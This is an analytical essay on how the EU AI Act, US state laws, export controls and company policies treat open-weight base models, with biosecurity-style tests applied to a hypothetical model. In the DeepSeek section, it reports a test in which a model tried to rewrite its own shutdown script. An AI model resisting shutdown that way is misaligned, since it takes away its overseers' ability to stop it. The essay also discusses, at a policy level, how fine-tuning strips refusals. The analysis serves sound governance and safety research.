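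The working test is in the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). A model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic) and it can generate language, or images or video from text. A model with a billion parameters takes roughly that much computing to train on a large amount of data. A common rule of thumb puts the number of operations at six times the parameters in use times the number of tokens. TrueBase uses 13 billion parameters for each token, so its training took about

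6 × 13 billion × 10 trillion ≈ 7.8 × 10²³ operations

This is nearly eight times the threshold. The full base model, with 17 trillion tokens, took about 1.3 × 10²⁴.

A base model that solves 80% of school arithmetic problems when its prompt includes worked examples would probably count as able to perform a wide range of tasks competently, though its developer might object that it may answer a question with more questions. The guidelines exempt models that lack generality, but the European Commission's examples are mostly single-purpose models, such as ones that play chess or transcribe speech. The Act's definition also mentions training by "self-supervision at scale", the technical name for learning to predict text from the text itself, which fits base models well.

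A release counts only if it is part of a commercial activity, although it can be free of charge. A company that publishes a base model would find it hard to deny a commercial purpose. A university group might have a better case that its release is not commercial.

For a model like TrueBase, the Act's duties have little to do with danger. They fall on the provider, meaning whoever develops a model, or has it developed, and puts it on the market under their own name. Providers normally have to document the model, inform companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Those outside the EU also need a representative there. According to the European Commission, a provider that publishes the weights under a free and open-source licence can be exempt from everything except the copyright policy and the summary. Such a provider can check who is downloading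 the model without losing the exemption, if the checks do not discriminate unfairly.

The EU AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations is as capable as the most advanced models and therefore poses "systemic risk". The open-source exemption no longer applies to such a model, and its provider takes on safety duties. The provider must evaluate the model, including with adversarial tests, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the weights from theft. Trinity Large was trained with about 13% of the threshold number of operations.

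A provider can contest the label by arguing that its model is less capable than the best ones. The European Commission asks about "achieved or anticipated capabilities", including forecast test results, so a provider that planned to post-train its base model could hardly rely on the model's poor scores from before that training. The Commission also does not accept safeguards as a reason to remove the label, so a promise to add refusals later would not help.

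### When a model's life begins

Under the guidelines, a model's lifecycle begins at the start of its large pretraining run and includes everything the provider does to the model afterward, before or after release. By this reasoning, the four Trinity checkpoints are one model, so Arcee AI could not tell the regulator that TrueBase is a separate and less risky product.

This matters most for models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, because their providers must assess risk throughout the model's life. The European Commission expects more thorough checks before key decisions, and publishing the base weights would surely be one. The provider must also notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will exceed this threshold. Companies allocate computing power well in advance, so the notice may be due before pretraining starts.

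However, the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. A company could argue that a base model on its own servers is still in development, so the Act places no duties on it. The guidelines quote this exemption but don't explain how it fits with a model lifecycle that starts at pretraining. It is hard to read the exemption as covering every unreleased model, because early notification would then make little sense, but a court would have to settle the question.

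The exemption ends when the model reaches the market. The first upload to a public repository for download in the EU counts as reaching the market, and so does internal use that is essential to a product or service for others. Describing a public release as meant for research, as Arcee AI does with TrueBase, would not preserve the exemption.

### The one-third test

The European Commission treats someone who modifies another developer's model as the provider of the modified model only if the change is significant. Its indicator of a significant change is that the modification uses more than a third as much computing as went into the original model.

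Suppose a company downloads the weights of DeepSeek-V3 and repeats the training that turned it into R1. Training V3 took about 2.79 million processor-hours, most of them for pretraining, so the Act's one-third threshold for becoming a provider would be 929,000 hours, or about $1.9 million at $2 an hour. The reasoning training took 147,000 hours, or 5% of the original total. The company would have to repeat it more than six times to become a provider, so it could produce one of the best-known reasoning models of 2025 and have no obligations under the Act's rules for model providers.

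Processor-hours only roughly approximate operations, but the guidelines' counting rules reduce the finisher's share further. A finisher can leave out failed experiments, which for Olmo 3 took far more computing than the final post-training runs. It can also leave out the computing used to train a stronger model whose answers it copies. For models without systemic risk, the guidelines count only computing that contributes directly to updating the weights. In reinforcement learning, much of the computing goes into generating attempts, and a finisher could argue that this does not count.

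The limit is much lower if a finisher doesn't know how much computing the original model took and can't estimate it. For a model without systemic risk, it becomes a third of 10²³ operations. That would be about 2.5% of the computing used to pretrain Trinity Large, so a finisher that used 5% would then count as a provider. The less a developer discloses, the more likely it is that the duties will pass to the finisher. The lower limit should seldom apply to published base models, because anyone who knows the number of parameters and training tokens can estimate the computing used.

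The European Commission gives two main reasons for using a ratio rather than a fixed limit. The same change takes more computation on a big model than on a small one, so a fixed limit would treat the two unequally. The Commission also argues that the original provider can't reasonably foresee how a very large modification will change the systemic risk. This implies that the provider should foresee the effects of smaller modifications, which would include nearly all post-training. If so, the developer of a base model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations has to consider what others will turn it into.

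Nobody has to do this below that threshold. The developer of a base model the size of Trinity must have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data, but anyone who post-trains the model with 5% as much computing has no obligations as a model provider. If the finished model turned out to be dangerous, the Commission could still designate it as a systemic risk, but only after learning about it.

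The amount of computing used is also a poor measure of how much a model has changed. Two months of post-training transformed Trinity's mathematics scores, while removing a model's refusals takes very little computing. The guidelines partly allow for this, because their test is whether a modification significantly changes a model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, and they call the one-third figure only "indicative". But most companies that finish base models will believe the simpler version on the European Commission's question-and-answer page, which is that they become providers "only in exceptional circumstances", specifically when they pass the one-third mark.

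The Commission acknowledges that few modifications meet the one-third computing threshold today, but expects more to meet it as post-training grows. Post-training's share of computing has been rising but is still far below a third. A developer whose changes meet the threshold has to document only those changes and the training data it used, unless the original model posed a systemic risk. In that case, the developer takes on the full safety duties for the modified model.

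Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to test models, order providers to recall them from the market, and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Once people have downloaded a base model, a recall can do little beyond stopping its official distribution.

### What the Code of Practice adds

Most of the detail on safety testing is in a voluntary Code of Practice from July 2025, which companies can sign to show that they comply with the EU AI Act. Its safety chapter covers only models with systemic risk. Companies that don't sign must show compliance another way, and the European Commission warns them to expect more requests for information, including about changes made to a model during its life.

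Under the code, developers should draw out a model's abilities at least as well as realistic misusers could. The methods it lists include fine-tuning, tools and extra computing while the model answers. A realistic misuser of a closed chatbot may be someone who writes clever prompts, but for a published base model it is someone who finishes its training. A developer that tested a base model only with a few worked examples in the prompt would therefore not meet the standard.

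Of these rules, this one comes closest to requiring a test of the finished form. But the code does not specify how much money or skill the misuser has. A developer could get very different results depending on whether it assumes an amateur with $100 or a company willing to repeat R1's training.

Signatories also agree to carry out lighter checks during development, at points they set in advance. These points can depend on the amount of computing used or the stage of development, so a company could include the end of pretraining but doesn't have to. The lighter checks need not meet the standards for a full evaluation. A company that published only its finished models might reasonably test lightly at the end of pretraining, but a company that published the base weights would be making its most important release decision at that point.

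### State laws in the United States

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to "frontier models". The law defines a foundation model as one trained on a broad data set, designed for general output and adaptable to many distinct tasks. A base model easily meets this definition, and adaptability is arguably its main feature. A foundation model counts as a frontier model if its training used more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's higher threshold and about 75 times what Trinity Large used.

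The compute count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material changes by the developer. A base model trained with just under 10²⁶ operations can therefore cross the threshold during post-training. If the developer had published the base weights before then, the law would not yet have applied to the model at the time of release.

California's SB 53 treats companies that finish someone else's base model differently. It defines a frontier developer as someone who has trained, or begun to train, a frontier model and has used, or intends to use, enough computing to meet the threshold. A finisher that spent 10²⁵ operations on another developer's base model would not qualify, even if the original training took ten times as much. The law has no equivalent of the one-third test, and a finisher would need more than 10²⁶ operations of its own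 to be sure of being covered.

Publishing the weights of a large enough base model counts as deployment. The law defines deployment as making a model available to a third party for "use, modification, copying, or combination with other software", and a public download allows all of these. The law exempts access given mainly to develop or evaluate the model. This exemption would cover a testing laboratory, but it would be hard to apply to everyone who can download the weights.

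The developer must publish a transparency report by the day of deployment. A developer with annual revenue of more than $500 million must also publish a safety framework and summarize its assessments of catastrophic risk. These duties would apply to a base release, and a substantially modified version would need a new report. But the law lets the developer set its assessment method in its framework. A company could describe how it tested the base model and say nothing about fine-tuning, unless it had promised in its framework to cover it.

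New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. The state legislature amended it to follow California's definitions closely, so it should treat fine-tuning and deployment in much the same way. The same is probably true of Illinois's SB 315, a similar law. Morrison Foerster, a law firm, describes SB 315 in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. An auditor could check whether a company had tested its base model as its framework says, which neither California nor New York requires.

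### Export controls on weights

In January 2025, the US Commerce Department issued a rule that would have required licences to export the weights of the most advanced closed models, those trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The rule did not cover published weights. Four months later, the department announced that it would not enforce the rule and would rescind it. No general licensing rule for model weights appears to have replaced it.

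The department can still act in particular cases. According to *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, an October 2026 analysis in Lawfare, the department used export controls in June to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on July 1. Anthropic could shut off access because both models were closed.

American export law generally doesn't cover technology that its owner has published. If the government required a licence for a base model, a company would need one to send the weights to a single foreign partner, but it might avoid the requirement by publishing them for anyone to download. A similar oddity arises with gene sequences. Excluding published material makes sense for research papers, because openness is valuable in itself and nobody can control what everyone has read, but it makes less sense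 when the decision is whether to publish in the first place.

In the summer of 2026, the US political debate was mostly about foreign models entering the country. *Our position on open-weights models* (Amodei, 2026) cites reports that some US officials were considering banning American companies from using Chinese open-weight models. Such a ban would limit which models legitimate businesses could build on, but it would be much harder to enforce against a small group working with a downloaded copy.

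### DeepSeek's two approvals

None of these laws distinguishes clearly between letting people use a model on a website and giving them the weights. DeepSeek now makes that distinction in its policy on systemic risk, a summary of which it published on December 3, 2026. The policy requires separate approvals for the two kinds of release, so a model approved for hosted use does not automatically qualify for download, according to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026).

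DeepSeek will test every candidate for open release without the filters it runs on its own service, because those filters do not come with the weights (刘, 2026, *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*). The tests cover cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. ChinaTechNews reports that in one test from Concordia AI's assessment of a DeepSeek model a week earlier, the model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script 40% of the time without the filters and 12% with them.

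DeepSeek then places the model in one of three tiers for each of the four areas, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026), so a model could be in the lowest tier for biology and the highest for hacking. The conditions below come from 程's *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源* (2026).

| Tier | How the model compares | Conditions for publishing the weights |
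|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | Allowed after the ordinary assessment |
| L2 | Level with or above the strongest open-weight model, but below the leading closed models | Analysis of how close the model is to the company's red lines; strict safeguards, preferably ones that still work after release; approval by the ethics committee; the company also considers releasing in stages |
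| L3 | Level with or above the leading closed models | Not allowed unless the analysis shows a documented margin of safety below the red lines |

The tiers avoid one weakness of judging releases by marginal risk. An L1 model is by definition weaker than a model already available, so L1 releases can't raise the highest level of ability among open models, however many there are. L2 models can raise it, but they face extra conditions. The upper boundary will still move as closed models improve. The red lines are meant to set a fixed limit, though DeepSeek has yet to show how it will measure the margin of safety. DeepSeek also says it will record how much each release adds to the total risk over time. 程 lists this contribution alongside the severity, likelihood and uncertainty of each harm.

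The policy's value for base models depends on which version the company tests. Neither 程 nor 刘 describes any separate treatment of base models, or any test after hostile fine-tuning. Testing a model without the website's filters shows how its current weights behave, but not how it would behave after a finisher changes them. If DeepSeek tested a base model on its own, its low scores might put it in L1, and the company could publish it without the committee's approval. If DeepSeek placed the base model in the same tier as the finished version, the base release would face the same conditions. The second approach would take very little extra work, because DeepSeek finishes its models anyway.

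DeepSeek's ethics committee has at least seven members, from management and the safety, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams. It can invite outside experts, but DeepSeek is still approving its own releases. 刘 doubts whether AI companies will keep such promises when safety conflicts with their commercial interests. One test for an open-weight developer will be whether it ever holds back a model that its competitors would publish.

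### Staged release

Thinking Machines wants to widen access in steps. A small group would use the model over the internet first, and then the general public would, with the company monitoring their use. The next step would be hosted fine-tuning, and the last would be publishing the weights. At each step, the company would choose the most open option that the evidence supports. It does not promise to publish the weights, but a model that is too risky to publish now could become safe enough later if defences improve.

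Early access lets defenders find and repair weaknesses before attackers have the same tool. Hosted fine-tuning lets vetted groups build defences, such as a model trained to find and fix software flaws. Selected safety researchers could examine the weights directly. The company acknowledges that defenders learn by using capable models, but that each extension of access also lets in more people who might misuse them.

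For a base model, the fine-tuning step would be the most informative. While still able to close accounts, the developer could see what customers made from the model and how much finishing improved it, which tests before release can only estimate. Customers who knew the company was watching would probably not attempt anything criminal, so the developer would learn much more about how far skilled people can improve a model than about how many would misuse it.

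Thinking Machines does not discuss base models separately. Its staged release follows a sensible order, but the company hasn't yet said what evidence would justify moving from one step to the next, or what would make it stop. Staged release also works only once for each model, because publishing the base weights ends the process for every version that others can make from them.

### Anthropic and the other closed developers

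Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* reported on July 22, 2026, that the two companies took a similar position on open weights. Amodei's statement opposing a ban followed five days later. Closed developers stand to gain from closer scrutiny of open models, and critics such as David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, say that safety rules could protect the largest companies from competition.

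Anthropic asks for something narrower. According to The Next Web (2026), the company objects to open models that developers built by copying closed ones, trained on smuggled chips or released without safety testing. Amodei worries most that authoritarian governments will build the most powerful models, and he says that whether they publish the weights is irrelevant to that danger.

The open letter from technology companies had argued that openness makes safeguards easier to develop and helps defenders. Amodei thinks the opposite is at least as likely, and says in his statement for Anthropic that rigorous testing before release should settle such questions. He wants testing to be mandatory for all sufficiently capable models, but he doesn't say whether a developer should judge a base model's capability before or after finishing it. If developers judge it before, they could avoid the tests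 by publishing the model unfinished.

Closed developers have given more thought to testing unfinished models for their own use. Google DeepMind's first Frontier Safety Framework, from May 2024, aimed to test for dangerous abilities after every sixfold increase in effective computing power and every three months of progress in fine-tuning. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of October 2024 called for a full assessment after a fourfold increase in effective computing power or six months of progress in fine-tuning. Both companies have since rewritten these policies, but the idea is useful because it treats better post-training as a reason to retest even when the base model hasn't changed.

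The tests in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 are meant to approximate the full ability that an adversary could extract from a model OpenAI is about to deploy. They use a version of the model that almost never refuses requests, with the best available tools. To apply this standard to a base model, OpenAI would have to post-train it before testing. The framework does not discuss releasing base models, and OpenAI released its open-weight gpt-oss models only in post-trained form.

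These policies mostly concern models that stay on a company's own servers, where an early test can lead to better security or a delay. 刘 reports two recent examples. OpenAI said on November 18, 2026 that it had paused some internal training to meet its safety standards, and Anthropic has put off pretraining its next model from November to January to improve its protections. Delaying pretraining is the only measure here that takes effect before a base model exists.

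Google keeps its largest models closed but publishes pretrained versions of its smaller Gemma models. Its 2024 framework set no separate procedure for releasing a pretrained version. This omission is minor while the published models are small and well behind the best ones. It would matter much more if a company released the base version of a frontier model, because the company would have to account for years of post-training by other people when deciding whether to approve the release.

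## Which biological rules could be applied to base models

A company can still publish a base model without finding out what someone skilled in post-training could turn it into. Biological oversight handles unfinished things in five ways: a named list, a size threshold, a purpose test, a review of foreseeable results, and a convertibility test, which is based on what someone could turn the thing into. Regulators could adapt all five to base models, but the different approaches would lead to different decisions about the same model.

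The differences are easier to see with a hypothetical model. A company of 40 people has pretrained a base model, Heron, on 20 trillion tokens. Heron uses 30 billion parameters for each token, so training took about 3.6 × 10²⁴ operations, and the processors cost about $6 million. The company wants to publish the weights for researchers and has no plans to post-train the model.

With worked examples in the prompt, Heron scores 25 out of 100 on a written test of practical virology. The best available open model scores 55 with its refusals removed. In this example, regulators have set a limit of 70, the score at which they think a model would give real help to someone making a biological weapon. No actual test has such a limit yet.

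### Lists, size and purpose

The American export directive of June 2026 is the closest thing to a named list of AI models. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) explains that the directive required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign person access to Claude Mythos 5 or Fable 5, even inside the United States. Because the company could not check every user's nationality in real time, it switched both models off for everyone.

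Heron would not be on a list, because it is new. Regulators could add it later, but by then people would have copies. The entry would also have to cover everything that finishers made from Heron, under any name. Tse and colleagues describe hidden fingerprints that can link a modified model to its source, but say these are harder to maintain when the weights are open. A list would be most useful to websites that host models, which could take down listed models and any copies they recognized.

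A size threshold is easier to apply early because a developer can estimate how much computing a model will need before training starts. Heron is above the EU's lower threshold and below its higher one, so the company would have to provide some documentation but not run safety tests. However, computing is a poor measure of danger. A larger dose of a toxin can harm more people, but two models trained with the same amount of computing may differ greatly in their knowledge of virology.

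The threshold would also go out of date. If the computing needed to reach a given ability halved each year, a model trained with just under 10²⁵ operations three years from now would match one trained with about 8 × 10²⁵ today. A threshold is still a sensible way to choose which models to examine more closely. Özcan and colleagues found that some of the ten most downloaded open text models in July 2025 were about 400 times larger than others, and the smallest need less scrutiny than the largest.

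Heron would easily pass a purpose test, since the company is publishing it for research. But the company will never learn the purposes of most people who download it, and licence terms may not restrain them. Özcan and colleagues cite allegations that people used Meta's open models for Chinese military purposes, which Meta's licence prohibited.

A purpose test makes more sense for finishers. An offence like the American one for possessing biological agents could cover someone who trains a model on a large collection of hazardous papers without a legitimate reason. This would let the police act before an attack, but it would not affect the decision to publish Heron.

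### Reviewing foreseeable results

A review board could consider whether Heron was likely to lead to a dangerous model, both before training and again before release. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (2026) proposes something similar for new biological data that could be used to train AI models. It borrows from research policies under which scientists judge whether a dangerous result is "reasonably anticipated", and argues that the rules should bind private developers as well as people with government grants. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) recommends assessing AI-enabled biological research before it begins and throughout the work, and considering whether a safer alternative exists.

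Such reviews can stop some work while letting most of it continue. Anderson-Samways and Acharya (2023) studied the select agent programme in *Catching bugs*, written for the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy. They report that laboratories submitted 113 requests for possibly restricted experiments between 2014 and 2021. Officials found that 20 met the definition of a restricted experiment and refused eight of those 20.

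Heron's reviewers would have much less information. In 2010, the National Research Council concluded that it would be many decades before regulators could predict a pathogen's dangerous traits reliably enough from its genome. Anderson-Samways and Acharya fear that AI abilities may be just as hard to predict. But the developer can post-train a base model and test the result without anyone making a pathogen, so nobody has to predict from the weights alone what the model could become.

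### A convertibility test

A convertibility test would start from an assumption about how much money, time and skill a malicious actor has to post-train a base model. The developer, or an outside laboratory, would then use those resources to make the most dangerous version of the model it could, and test that version. OpenAI did something like this with gpt-oss, although it started from a nearly finished model. Partnership on AI's *Risk Mitigation Strategies for the Open Foundation Model Value Chain*, based on a 2024 workshop, mentions fine-tuning a base model to make it as prone to harmful behaviour as possible.

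Developers rarely specify the attacker they have in mind. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) compared the safety policies of 12 companies. The coding company Magic described a talented computer science undergraduate with three months and $1 million of computing, but others used labels such as "low-skilled" or "well-resourced" without defining them.

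Zhang proposes standard levels for six attributes of attackers, including money, time and technical skill. The five money levels run from under $1,000 to over $10 million and reflect what real attackers have spent. Nearly all of 40 terrorist plots in Western Europe cost less than $50,000, while the September 11 attacks cost roughly $900,000 in today's money. Only the top two of the five skill levels include altering a model's weights, so a group that wanted to post-train a base model would need to have or hire someone at one of those levels.

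The table shows invented results for Heron, with the best existing open model given the same resources.

| Assumed finisher | Money | Time | Heron | Best existing open model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One person who has fine-tuned small models | $1,000 | 1 week | 34 | 55 |
| A few machine learning engineers | $50,000 | 1 month | 52 | 58 |
| A team that has post-trained large models | $400,000 | 6 months | 70 | 62 |

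Tse and colleagues would tie release to results like these. They allow full release, the green zone, only if the risk is broadly acceptable for both the base model and harmful modifications of it. A yellow zone calls for restricted or staged release, and a red zone for suspending the release. Heron would be green against the first two finishers and red against the third, so the decision depends almost entirely on which finisher the regulator chooses.

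The company should not make that choice, because it has an incentive to assume an attacker with little money or skill. SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* notes that companies often set the scope of outside testing themselves. Özcan and colleagues want AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models, to develop risk thresholds and testing methods. An institute could also ask police and intelligence agencies what hostile groups can afford. Zhang wants outside auditors to check whether each test matches the stated attacker, and a public registry to record the attacker's profile before anyone knows the results.

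Falling costs would date any budget. If C is what it costs today to bring a model to the limit, B is the budget in the test, and the cost halves every h years, a finisher with budget B can reach the limit after

t = h × log₂(C / B) years

For Heron, C is $400,000. If the institute tests with $50,000 and costs halve every year, Heron passes now, but a finisher with that budget could make it dangerous in three years' time. If costs halve every six months, that happens in 18 months. These rates are illustrative, but AI agents became much better at post-training small models during 2026.

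Since the company cannot withdraw the weights, the test should allow for falling costs. To protect for three years against a finisher with $50,000, the institute would have to test with $400,000 today if costs fall at the slower rate. It would also need to update the budget every year for new models. Hyperdimensional's *AI biorisk a dose of reality* objects that rules for leading companies don't account for how soon today's frontier becomes outdated. Updating the budget answers part of this objection, but pretraining a model like Heron may eventually become cheap enough for small groups to do themselves, and no rule about releases would help then.

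The test is expensive for small developers. Spending $400,000 would add 7% to Heron's processor bill, but 18% to the $2.2 million cost of training the larger Olmo 3 base model. Stopping at $50,000 would be cheaper, but it would have missed Heron's rise from 52 to 70. A size threshold could exempt small models, and a public institute could run the test for universities that can't afford it.

Passing the test would not prove that a model was safe, because another team might do better than the tester. Zhang quotes David Krueger, a machine learning professor, who told Canadian legislators that tests can show an AI system is dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe." The test also creates a dangerous model, which the tester must guard or delete. The institute should therefore publish the result but not the training method.

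The five rules lead to these decisions about Heron:

| Rule | Decision | Most likely mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Named list | Publish | Listing the model only after people have downloaded it |
| Size threshold | Publish with documentation | Missing a capable model that took little computing |
| Purpose test | Publish for research | Judging the developer's purpose but not the finisher's |
| Foreseeable result | Depends on the board | Guessing wrongly what finishing will add |
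| Convertibility test | Publish at a $50,000 budget, withhold at $400,000 | Assuming too weak or too strong a finisher |

A combination of these rules would work better than any one alone. A model's size could determine whether it needs a convertibility test, and the test result could determine how the developer releases it. Anderson-Samways and Acharya praise a similar mixture in Canada, which requires laboratories working with human pathogens to have a licence and assess their risks. Canada reserves its strictest rules for a list of agents that accounts for only 0.2% of the regulated work.

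### Lighter treatment for a filtered model

The select agent rules exclude some weakened strains, and regulators could similarly exclude base models trained on filtered data. If the company retrained Heron without hazardous virology papers and applied for an exemption, it would have to show that the filtered model stays below 70 even when a finisher adds a search tool and whatever papers the assumed group could collect. A test without those additions would measure only the model's performance when nobody tries to restore the missing knowledge.

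The exemption might be worth less than it seems. If collecting the papers costs $40,000, a finisher needs $440,000 instead of $400,000 to bring Heron to the limit. With costs halving every year, the filter delays a finisher with a fixed budget by about seven weeks. But a test that specified only a budget would miss most of the filter's value, because the finisher would also need someone who knows which papers matter, and many groups may not have a biologist.

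A version with its dangerous ability restored would lose the exemption, as a weakened strain would, and whoever restored the ability would become responsible. A drug company that trained Heron on virology papers would have to register, keep the weights secure and control who used them. Some companies might restore the ability by accident while training on ordinary medical literature, so they would need a cheap test to detect it.

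These duties would do little to stop a criminal finisher, and unmodified copies of Heron would remain exempt. Before granting an exemption, regulators should therefore consider how easily someone could restore the ability. If a restored version appeared online, they would also have good reason to refuse an exemption to the next model with the same filter.

### Where the comparison fails

Much of biosecurity depends on controlling physical objects. GovAI's *A Biosafety Agenda for AI-Bio Governance* gives tracking dangerous materials and controlling who can access them as two typical measures. If the government revokes a laboratory's registration, the laboratory must stop using its select agents, and inspectors can check its freezers. Anyone with Heron's weights can copy them at almost no cost, and no inspector could find every copy. Rules that can control a pathogen for as long as it exists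 would therefore control an open model mainly before its weights are published.

DNA companies can also check each order, so they may still stop a customer who behaves suspiciously on a tenth order. But someone who downloads Heron can use it indefinitely without going back to a supplier.

Heron also differs from a listed virus because its abilities are general. A laboratory that gives up the virus loses one line of research, but people who can't get Heron lose a tool for translation, programming and many other uses. A biology test is also not enough for a general model, which might be harmless in virology but dangerous in hacking.

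A base model is less alarming than a pathogen fragment in one respect, because it supplies knowledge rather than part of the physical thing an attacker needs. Someone with a finished Heron would still need materials, equipment and practical skill, and a DNA company might still refuse their order. Hacking has no equivalent physical step, so the decision to release a model matters more for hacking risks.

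### Arguments over the analogy

Anderson-Samways and Acharya make the most detailed case for learning from biosecurity. They argue that in both fields technology changes quickly, experts disagree about extreme risks, and harm can occur during development. The select agent programme shows that a government can license dangerous research before it leads to a product. It suspended or revoked ten registrations between 2003 and 2016, when about 300 organizations were registered. That is good evidence that officials enforce the rules, but weaker evidence that the rules prevented any attacks.

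*Biorisk is an Unhelpful Analogy for AI Risk* argues that the differences between biological and AI risks matter more than the similarities. Pathogens attack bodies, which scientists increasingly understand, while AI can also harm computer systems, institutions and infrastructure. Biology has mature safety standards and established organizations that receive reports of disease, and according to the essay, AI has neither. The point about reporting is partly out of date, since the EU now requires developers of the largest models to report serious incidents.

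A reader named Steve replied that an analogy can only be good or bad for a particular point. The essay's author accepted some narrow comparisons, but strongly opposed the general claim that AI "needs to be regulated the way biological pathogens are". Both are right. For base models, the comparison with pathogens supports testing what someone could make from an intermediate, but it gives no reason to expect registration to contain the copies.

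*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reviews how researchers compare AI with nuclear technology, and finds that several uses of the analogy do not depend on the two being similar. Likewise, the select agent programme can show that it is possible to license research even if models and microbes have little in common.

*Perspective*, a paper on biological AI, instead recommends learning from cybersecurity, which moved from guarding the boundary of a system to assuming that attackers will get in. For base models, this would mean assuming that someone will eventually finish training every published model, and preparing defences. This is good advice, but developing a new vaccine takes much longer than repairing a software flaw, which a company can often do in days.

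Hyperdimensional argues that software is a form of knowledge, which spreads in ways governments can't easily control. This is a strong argument against regulating copies of Heron. It is weaker against requiring a test before publication, when one company holds the weights and has spent $6 million on them. But a national test would not bind developers abroad. *Open Models, Closed Minds* (Stout, 2026) discusses a recent example, the Chinese model Kimi K3.

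### Costs to research and middle options

Select agent research gives some idea of how restrictions affect scientists. Anderson-Samways and Acharya cite surveys from 2004 and 2005 in which more than 20% of researchers said the rules affected their collaborations, and about 40% had spent research money on security upgrades. They also interviewed an official who knew a scientist who faced a year's wait for registration. However, a literature review found contradictory evidence on whether the rules had held back innovation overall.

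Withholding Heron would mainly hurt interpretability researchers, who study how a model produces its answers, and people who compare models before and after post-training. Tse and colleagues note that some interpretability research needs direct access to the parameters, and that open weights help people adapt models to languages that commercial developers neglect. Much of this work can use smaller models.

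One compromise is to give the weights only to vetted laboratories. This preserves most research, but one leak ends the protection. If 50 laboratories had copies and each had a 1% chance of leaking them in a year, the chance of at least one leak that year would be about 40%. Letting researchers examine and alter the weights on a secure server, without downloading them, would be safer but slower and less convenient, and somebody would have to pay for the processors.

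Delaying publication gives defenders time to prepare. Tse and colleagues describe how the developer of GLM-5.3 first let vetted security partners evaluate the model, then widened access, and published the full weights only after completing its safety evaluations. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) compares release strategies using a mathematical model. Controlled access did best when misuse would be severe and adversaries were slow to find a substitute. Open release with safeguards did best when misuse would be moderate, and the range of cases in which it did best grew as adversaries found substitutes faster.

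That result supports holding Heron back for now, because no other open model reaches 70 at the same cost. If one did next year, delaying Heron further would achieve much less. The paper also finds that early access for a selected group can replace broad access only if the group resembles the organizations at risk. For example, giving a few large security companies early access to Heron might do little for small hospitals.

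Hosted fine-tuning would let many more people work with the model. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) objects that restricting weights doesn't prevent misuse through fine-tuning, since researchers removed safeguards this way from both the open model Llama 2 and the closed GPT-3.5 Turbo. But the host of a closed model can delete a customer's fine-tuned version if it proves dangerous.

Heron's best compromise is probably to offer most users hosted fine-tuning and give researchers who need the weights secure access to them. The company could also train a much smaller base model on the same data and publish it openly if it passes the convertibility test.
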